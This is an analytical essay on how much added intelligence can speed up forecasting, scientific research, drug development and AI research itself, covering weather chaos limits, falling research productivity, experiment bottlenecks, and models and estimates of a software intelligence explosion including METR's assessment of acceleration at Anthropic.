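Alexander admits that he guessed some of the numbers behind these estimates with rough arithmetic and help from AI. The chess anchor is the hardest to defend, since the handicap a chess engine can give a champion depends on the rules of chess and has no obvious equivalent in politics. The other two assume that the next advance will be about as large as an earlier one, which is the point in dispute. The anchors still help show how valuable a modest-looking ceiling could be. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent.

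An average of 54 per cent can reflect a larger advantage than it suggests. Suppose the market stands at 50 per cent on many questions, and a well-calibrated AI gives one side a 64 per cent chance each time. That side wins 64 per cent of the time, so the probability the AI gives to what actually happens averages 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 54 per cent. The AI would improve the Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.23, but a trader who followed it would pay 50 cents for contracts worth 64 cents on average, a return of 28 per cent before fees.

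Finance provides some evidence that forecasts can be better than those of professionals. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared company earnings forecasts from the startup Samaya with analysts' estimates, and the AI was more accurate 40 times out of 50. Luck is very unlikely to explain this. But about three-quarters of large American companies report higher profits than analysts predicted, partly because the companies steer expectations downwards. An AI could therefore win often just by raising the analysts' figures a little, and its success would then be better evidence about the analysts' incentives than about the limits of forecasting.

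Forecasts of AI progress also contain reducible error. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A single surprise, such as AI's success with the Millennium Prize problems, could be due to chance, but forecasters who notice that they keep erring in the same direction can correct for it. He also suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may involve very little chance, because someone who fully understood AI and economics could know most of the answer now. Irreducible error probably varies so much between questions that no single limit on accuracy applies to all of geopolitics.

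### Weather: how many days does better measurement buy?

Physicists know the equations that govern the weather, so meteorologists can estimate how far ahead anyone could forecast it. Chaos limits the forecast because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they change the whole outcome. Edward Lorenz noticed this in the early 1960s, when he restarted a computer simulation from slightly rounded numbers and got completely different weather.

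Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches a level L. A forecast with starting error e then remains useful for 2 × log₂(L/e) days. A starting error of L/32 allows five doublings, or ten days, and halving that error adds two more days. Extending the forecast from ten days to 20 would require a starting error 32 times smaller, or L/1,024. Returns to better measurement are therefore logarithmic. Returns to spending are lower still if forecasters reduce random errors by averaging more instruments, because halving the error takes four times as many instruments.

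This calculation puts no limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, because each further halving adds two days. But Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger scales. If so, each improvement in detail would add less time than the one before. If the first added two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, the total could never exceed four days. Meteorologists have usually put the resulting limit at about two weeks. Peter Bauer and colleagues reported in 2015 that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about a day of range per decade, while computers and satellites improved enormously.

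In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned the two-week limit using GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. For dates throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

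Nobody could make such a forecast in advance, because the method uses the later weather to find the right starting point. Vonich and Hakim were testing whether a good enough starting point exists, and concluded that forecasts could go well beyond two weeks if the initial measurements were accurate enough. However, when they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21 per cent at most. Many of the adjustments apparently compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. These models also may not be chaotic enough to test the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. If GraphCast has the same weakness, it could make the weather seem more predictable than it is.

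Better reasoning has improved weather forecasts without better measurements. In 2023 the machine-learning model GraphCast used much the same observations as the leading conventional model and was more accurate on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. Some of the conventional model's error could therefore be reduced, even after decades of expert work.

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) argues that political forecasting will always be less accurate than weather forecasting. Acting on a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but governments respond to one another's moves and may respond to forecasts as well. Forecasters also lack information that others are hiding. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying spy planes over Cuba, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there.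 The lack of photographs limited what the analysts could know, although more thinking might have made them less certain.

Another of Brenner's examples suggests the opposite. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was sure that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. Because that evidence was available, the error was reducible. Brenner replies that AI can't cure closed minds. That is a reasonable ground for doubting that leaders would listen to a better forecast, but not for doubting that a machine could make one.

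Nobody has found a doubling time for errors in political forecasts, and researchers can't rerun history to see how often a war would have broken out. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision. About a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. In Freeciv, unlike in history, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times. They can then estimate the true probability of each outcome and measure how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

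## Scientific research: harder ideas and slow experiments

Scientists can test their ideas against the real world, which political forecasters mostly can't, but many experiments take months or years. Scientists also seem to achieve less per person than they used to. The United States puts far more effort into research than it did in the 1930s, yet its technology improves no faster. This is good evidence of falling returns to adding human researchers, but weaker evidence about what better researchers could achieve.

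### Progress per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. For example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between the early 1970s and 2014, a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen about 18-fold. The paper's estimate of the number of researchers is research spending divided by the pay of highly educated workers, so money spent on equipment counts too.

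The figures in the table come from an earlier version of the work, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). The ranges for crops and diseases depend on which research is counted.

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | growth in transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn | growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% |
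| Wheat | growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% |
| Cotton | growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% |
| New drugs | new types of molecule | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Cancer | years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −5.7% to −0.6% |
| Heart disease | years of life saved | 1968–2011 | −7.2% to −3.7% |
| Whole US economy | growth in total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists often use it as a measure of technology. Its growth rate fell by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity for the whole economy therefore fell by a factor of 41. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort just as often to keep growing at the same pace.

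Research productivity did not always decline steadily. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s, when each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that figure had fallen to just over one year. New methods may make a field easier for a while before it gets harder.

### Harder ideas and increasing returns in the same field

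To compare fields, Bloom and colleagues use a formula in which A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. For chips it is 0.2, so each doubling of transistor count reduces research productivity by about 13 per cent. For the whole economy it is 3.4, so doubling total factor productivity would reduce research productivity by about 90 per cent. Research productivity fell so fast for chips mainly because the industry expanded its research faster than anyone else, and so used up the easier ideas faster too.

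Under this formula, technology eventually grows in proportion to the total amount of research ever done, raised to the power 1/β. This exponent is 5 for chips and about 0.29 for the economy. Doubling the total would multiply the number of transistors by 32, but total factor productivity by only 1.23. Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns to research are strongly increasing when measured in transistors.

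Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on the units used to measure ideas. Researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if an idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but about 64,000 times more productive if it adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title in some ways. They also switch units for medicine, counting years of life instead of percentage growth.

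The critics also think total factor productivity is a very poor measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 per cent. Free services such as Wikipedia hardly register in it. This is a serious problem for measuring progress in any single decade, but probably not for measuring the long trend. Even if the official figures now miss two-thirds of progress, research productivity would still have fallen about 14-fold since the 1930s.

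*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that growth can continue despite falling research productivity, as long as research effort keeps rising. Human populations can't keep supplying more researchers indefinitely, which is one reason economists are interested in AI.

### More researchers and better researchers

The historical record mostly shows what happened when countries and companies hired more people of roughly the same kind. Some of the decline may come from hiring itself, for example because two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery. Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers adds only 68 per cent to the useful work, which lowered their estimate of the yearly decline for the economy from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent.

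Expansion may also have lowered researchers' average ability. Guzey and colleagues imagine that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th as talented people moved into software. Using results from studies of gifted children, they estimate that this alone could cut ideas per person fourfold. Combined with three other assumptions, it would turn the 18-fold fall in productivity into a twofold rise. They don't believe chip research got easier, and the fourfold figure is a guess. But if small differences in ability matter this much, output per person can fall even when returns to better researchers are high.

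A third possible cause is that people now have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. A model that has read the literature of every field would avoid much of this study.

Better researchers would still run into harder problems. Suppose AI permanently made every researcher ten times as productive, and nothing else changed. With β at 3.4, the economy would eventually be only about twice as productive as it would otherwise be, because faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner. With β at 0.2, the number of transistors would be 100,000 times as high, if the laws of physics allowed it. The same improvement in researchers could therefore have very different effects in different fields.

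### When experiments hold up progress

Research needs experiments as well as thought. A simple formula shows how the slower of the two can limit progress:

output = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/E)

Here I is the amount of intelligence and E is the amount of experimental work, and both start at 1. A one-year project might take six months of thinking followed by six months of laboratory work. Thinking twice as fast shortens the project to nine months, so output per year rises by a third. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves six months of laboratory work, so output per year can at most double.

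The answer changes if better thinking also improves the experiments. In the third column of the table, progress per experiment rises with the square root of intelligence. In the last column, simulation replaces 80 per cent of the experimental work, so only a tenth of the original project still has to be done in a laboratory.

| Intelligence (I) | Output if experiments stay the same | Output if experiments improve too | Output if simulation replaces 80% of experiments |
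|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | 10 |

Choosing better experiments can save a lot of work. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease in mice, and a laboratory can switch off any group of genes at once. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, while testing half of the remaining genes each time takes only ten. But no thinker could reliably find the gene with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments, because each one can at best halve the number of possibilities. So the "no limit" in the table can't hold forever.

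Simulation can replace an experiment only when scientists already know enough about the system to simulate it accurately, and they usually need experiments to learn that.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a more detailed model, in which a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many research tasks. When one task becomes cheap, the laboratory can spend the savings on the others. If it spends half its budget on thinking and thinking becomes free, it can pay for twice as many experiments, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. This helps only where more money buys more experiments, and doesn't speed up an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

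About two-thirds of research spending goes on people, and the rest on equipment, materials and buildings. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely good at everything machines already do in research, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If it became infinitely good at only half of those tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. The gains could be much larger if AI also took over research tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of these human tasks would speed up progress at most fourfold, while automating 90 per cent would allow a 225-fold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would require automating slightly more than half of them.

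These results assume bottlenecks about as strong as in the simple formula. Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found roughly that strength in the typical field. That study compared teams of people, so it measured how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. A clever machine might do more, or less, to make up for a slow experiment. Jones also notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate.

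The model also helps explain why AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in medicine. Jones expects superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly.

### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

Jones took the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks what would happen if a data centre held millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks more intelligence can add little when the other inputs it depends on are scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

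He lists five things that could limit it. Experiments have to wait for cells, animals and machines, and many depend on earlier results. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where brilliant theorists have too few measurements to choose between their theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Legal rules and people's habits slow change, and physics makes some things impossible.

Amodei still expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. With experiments fixed, the formula allows at most a doubling of speed, so a tenfold speed-up depends on AI improving the experiments too. Amodei imagines AI doing this by directing laboratory work and inventing new ways to measure and alter living things, like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that about one major discovery of this kind is made each year, and that together these discoveries account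 for more than half of all progress in biology.

His evidence that intelligence would produce more of them is that the same few researchers often make several, and that many came later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. Such delays are better evidence than repeated success, which may partly reflect the funding and staff that a first discovery attracts. Those advantages can't explain why useful facts went unused for decades. However, CRISPR's potential is much easier to see in hindsight, and nobody knows how many equally promising leads went nowhere.

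Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of biology into one year, because some experiments have to follow others. Over longer periods, he expects AI to get around many of these limits, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He adds in a footnote that AI will probably go on improving itself, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. One reader in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. The question is fair for regulations and laboratory methods, but less so for the time it takes to see whether a treatment prevents dementia.

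Amodei's follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is mainly about the dangers of AI, as the forum post *On the Adolescence of Technology* explains. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei again distinguished what AI can do from how quickly it changes the world. He expected AI to spread through the economy much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly, because people must still test, manufacture and distribute a cure after AI finds it.

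### The Brookings model of saturation

Kording and Marinescu apply the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual work. Output depends on both:

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors, τ is the weight on the physical sector, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, output requires both sectors and approaches a ceiling as I grows while P stays fixed. If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling. The bottleneck formula above is the case where ρ is −1 and τ is 0.5. Kording and Marinescu set ρ at about −0.67. With equal weights, unlimited intelligence would then multiply output by about 2.8.

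Kording and Marinescu focus mainly on wages. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into the physical sector. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall as people crowd into the remaining jobs. If the supply of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising during automation and later level off. Kording and Marinescu suggest that governments worried about wages could slow automation and encourage investment in physical equipment, though slower automation would also reduce growth.

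The ceiling follows from choosing a negative ρ, and nobody has measured ρ for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that they borrow a figure for how easily American factories can replace workers with machines. They hope to turn disputes about the future into disputes about measurable numbers. The model also assumes that AI doesn't expand physical production by itself. If companies used their earnings to build more robots, as Noah Smith expects, the ceiling would rise as P grew.

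They cite the computer revolution as evidence. Computing became far cheaper, but computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point to yearly economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Medical research productivity kept falling during those decades. This shows that cheap calculation soon runs into bottlenecks. But computers at the time could not choose experiments or form hypotheses, so the computer revolution is weaker evidence about machines that can.

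### More hypotheses than scientists can test

If AI makes it easier to come up with hypotheses but not to test them, testing becomes the bottleneck, and a longer list of hypotheses does not by itself speed up discovery. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and each has a 10 per cent chance of being right. It makes an average of one discovery a year, whether its list contains 20 hypotheses or 200. But if AI can pick out ten with a 30 per cent chance each, the laboratory makes an average of three discoveries with the same number of experiments. The return to added intelligence then depends on how well AI can judge hypotheses before anyone tests them.

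### Drug development: faster ideas or fewer failures

Drug trials show how much that judgement could be worth. In 2021 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, and its partners published widely used figures based on trials between 2011 and 2020. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on many more patients.

| Stage | Average duration | Share of drugs that advance | Drugs left out of 100 |
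|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52.0% | 52 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28.9% | 15 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 57.8% | 8.7 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 90.6% | 7.9 |

Clinical trials and regulatory review take about 10.5 years, and fewer than eight drugs in 100 get through. Finding a drug and preparing it for trials takes roughly another 5.5 years. If AI reduced that early work to a day, a successful drug would still take about 10.5 years, down from 16. Each project would finish about 1.5 times as fast, however intelligent the AI was.

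Choosing better drugs could achieve more. Suppose AI understood diseases well enough to double the success rate in phase II, from 28.9 to 57.8 per cent. Out of 100 drugs entering trials, nearly 16 would then reach patients instead of eight, and companies would run about 12 trials for each approved drug, down from 21. If every drug that entered trials succeeded, there would be almost 13 times as many approvals as now, but each drug would still go through trials as long as today's.

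More effective drugs could also make trials smaller. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the drug's effect divided by the typical spread between patients. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, and an effect of 0.4 only 100. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He points out that the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked very well, took only nine months to approve. But smaller trials mainly save time on recruitment. A trial of a drug meant to extend life by five years may still have to follow people for years.

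Early results for AI-designed drugs are mixed. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported that between 80 and 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, well above the industry average. In phase II, the success rate was about 40 per cent, which is not clearly better than usual, and the sample was very small. AI may already be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. Success in phase II depends more on whether scientists have understood the disease correctly, and most of the avoidable failures occur in that phase.

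## AI research: when diminishing returns still allow acceleration

Progress in AI can speed up further AI research, whereas a better cancer drug does not make cancer researchers any better at their work. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find, as they have in other fields, provided that AI added research effort faster than the problems got harder.

Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed. Only the software improves, through better algorithms, training methods and data. The software level, A, is how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of equal ability.

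### The condition for acceleration

Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly increase in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research effort, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the formula that Bloom and colleagues used. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If R stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises.

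If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the reinvestment return, r, which is also the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If λ is 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). At r = 1.5, cumulative research has to grow 1.59-fold for each doubling of software, so each doubling takes 59 per cent more research than the last. But AI does research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes about 79 per cent (1.59/2) as long as the last.

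| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed ten doublings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 135% | 20 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | 100% | the same |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 79% | a tenth as long |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 63% | a hundredth as long |

Returns to research diminish in every row, yet progress accelerates in the last two. Duplicated work makes doubling times change more gradually, but the threshold for acceleration is still r = 1. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.5, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the one before.

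Rising costs are therefore poor evidence against an explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should take less effort than the last, yet yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But in the table, effort per doubling rises even when progress accelerates. MMLU scores also can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

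Taken literally, the equation implies that any r above 1 leads to infinitely fast progress. If r were 1.5 and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. Nobody expects this to happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the result depends on the form of the equation. If A grew at a rate of A × log(A), for example, it would outpace every exponential without becoming infinite.

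Ord also considers the generation time, which is how long it takes to build an improved system and put it to work on the next one. Progress can become infinitely fast only if this time shrinks towards zero. If every generation took at least a month, progress could still become extremely fast, but only through larger gains in each generation. Ord adds that the equation describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, he treats the result as something of a lower bound.

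### Estimates of the reinvestment return

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both double every year, r is 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied this method to several kinds of software and got values between 1 and 4. They concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research.

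Tadepalli compares their range with earlier and later estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues from 2024, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from 2025.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
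| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

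Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency (work per chip on tasks AI already does) and capability (the share of tasks it can do), and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow everything else, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total work they can do.

Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07.

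Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of these tasks follow the same pattern as those of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate may well be too high, since Naam found that agents' horizon on OpenAI's own work had grown much more slowly than METR's trend.

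Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. Better data on efficiency would also do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The four estimates he pools range from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty.

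### How strong is the loop now?

AI does not yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

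In their data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude's score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. AI tools had no clear benefit at the start of that period, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with them. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, a little over half the required gain.

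Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because it relies on engineers' self-reports. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) criticised a similar survey at Anthropic for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

But an average can hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the tools are becoming much more useful.

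### Why the return may fall

Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay above 1. Some parts of AI software have little room for improvement. For example, if the program that runs a chip's basic calculations already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving the program can at most double its speed.

AI may also improve only some of the software. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

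A more capable system also isn't necessarily better at making further improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can keep producing better agents with a method that never improves. The new agents would be better at their tasks but wouldn't speed up the next round of improvement.

Some past improvements may depend on growing hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied advances between 2012 and 2023 that together made training almost 7,000 times as efficient. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale, because the main advances helped large training runs far more than small ones. If hardware stopped growing, improvements of this kind might soon stop too. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found these methods because companies were building ever larger models. With fixed hardware, researchers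 would have had more reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

Software must eventually reach physical limits, which Davidson and Houlden put between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. They base this partly on a comparison with human learning. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years, while the largest training runs of 2025 used hundreds of times as many. Estimates for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and people may learn far less efficiently than is possible.

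A distant limit does not guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose software can improve by 12 factors of ten, or about 40 doublings, before it reaches the limit, and r falls steadily to zero along the way. Acceleration ends when r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.5, that happens after software has improved about 10,000-fold; if it starts at 1.2, after only about 100-fold. Davidson and Houlden think an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but would be less likely to compress ten years into one.

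### Can thinking replace experiments?

Improving an AI system usually requires testing ideas on computers, often by training many small models. If these experiments are essential, a fixed number of chips will limit progress however many AI researchers there are, just as slow laboratory work limits progress in other sciences.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. They use the elasticity of substitution, which is how much companies change their mix of computing and researchers when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing relative to wages leads companies to use about 2 per cent more computing per researcher.

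If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have started one by themselves.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace computing quite easily.

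They then repeated the analysis with experiments near the size of the largest current models, instead of computing in general. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace such experiments at all.

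The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. (It may have defined research more broadly.)

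Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments need less compute, and their summary of the paper notes that past improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. This is a good answer if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but it is less helpful if they have to test ideas on models close to the best ones. Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on models as capable as today's, but the best models also improve, so its chips can still run only the same number of full-sized experiments.

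Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. That would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of feedback. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not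 have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

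METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The overall change in pace is still well below the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers had reported. Some of the difference is expected, because faster coding doesn't speed up every part of research.

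Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. If new AI tools suddenly double research effort, progress roughly doubles at once whatever the value of r. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find if r is 0.7, but keeps accelerating if r is 1.5. One year of data mostly captures the initial jump. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff throughout, while the condition for an explosion assumes that both stay fixed.

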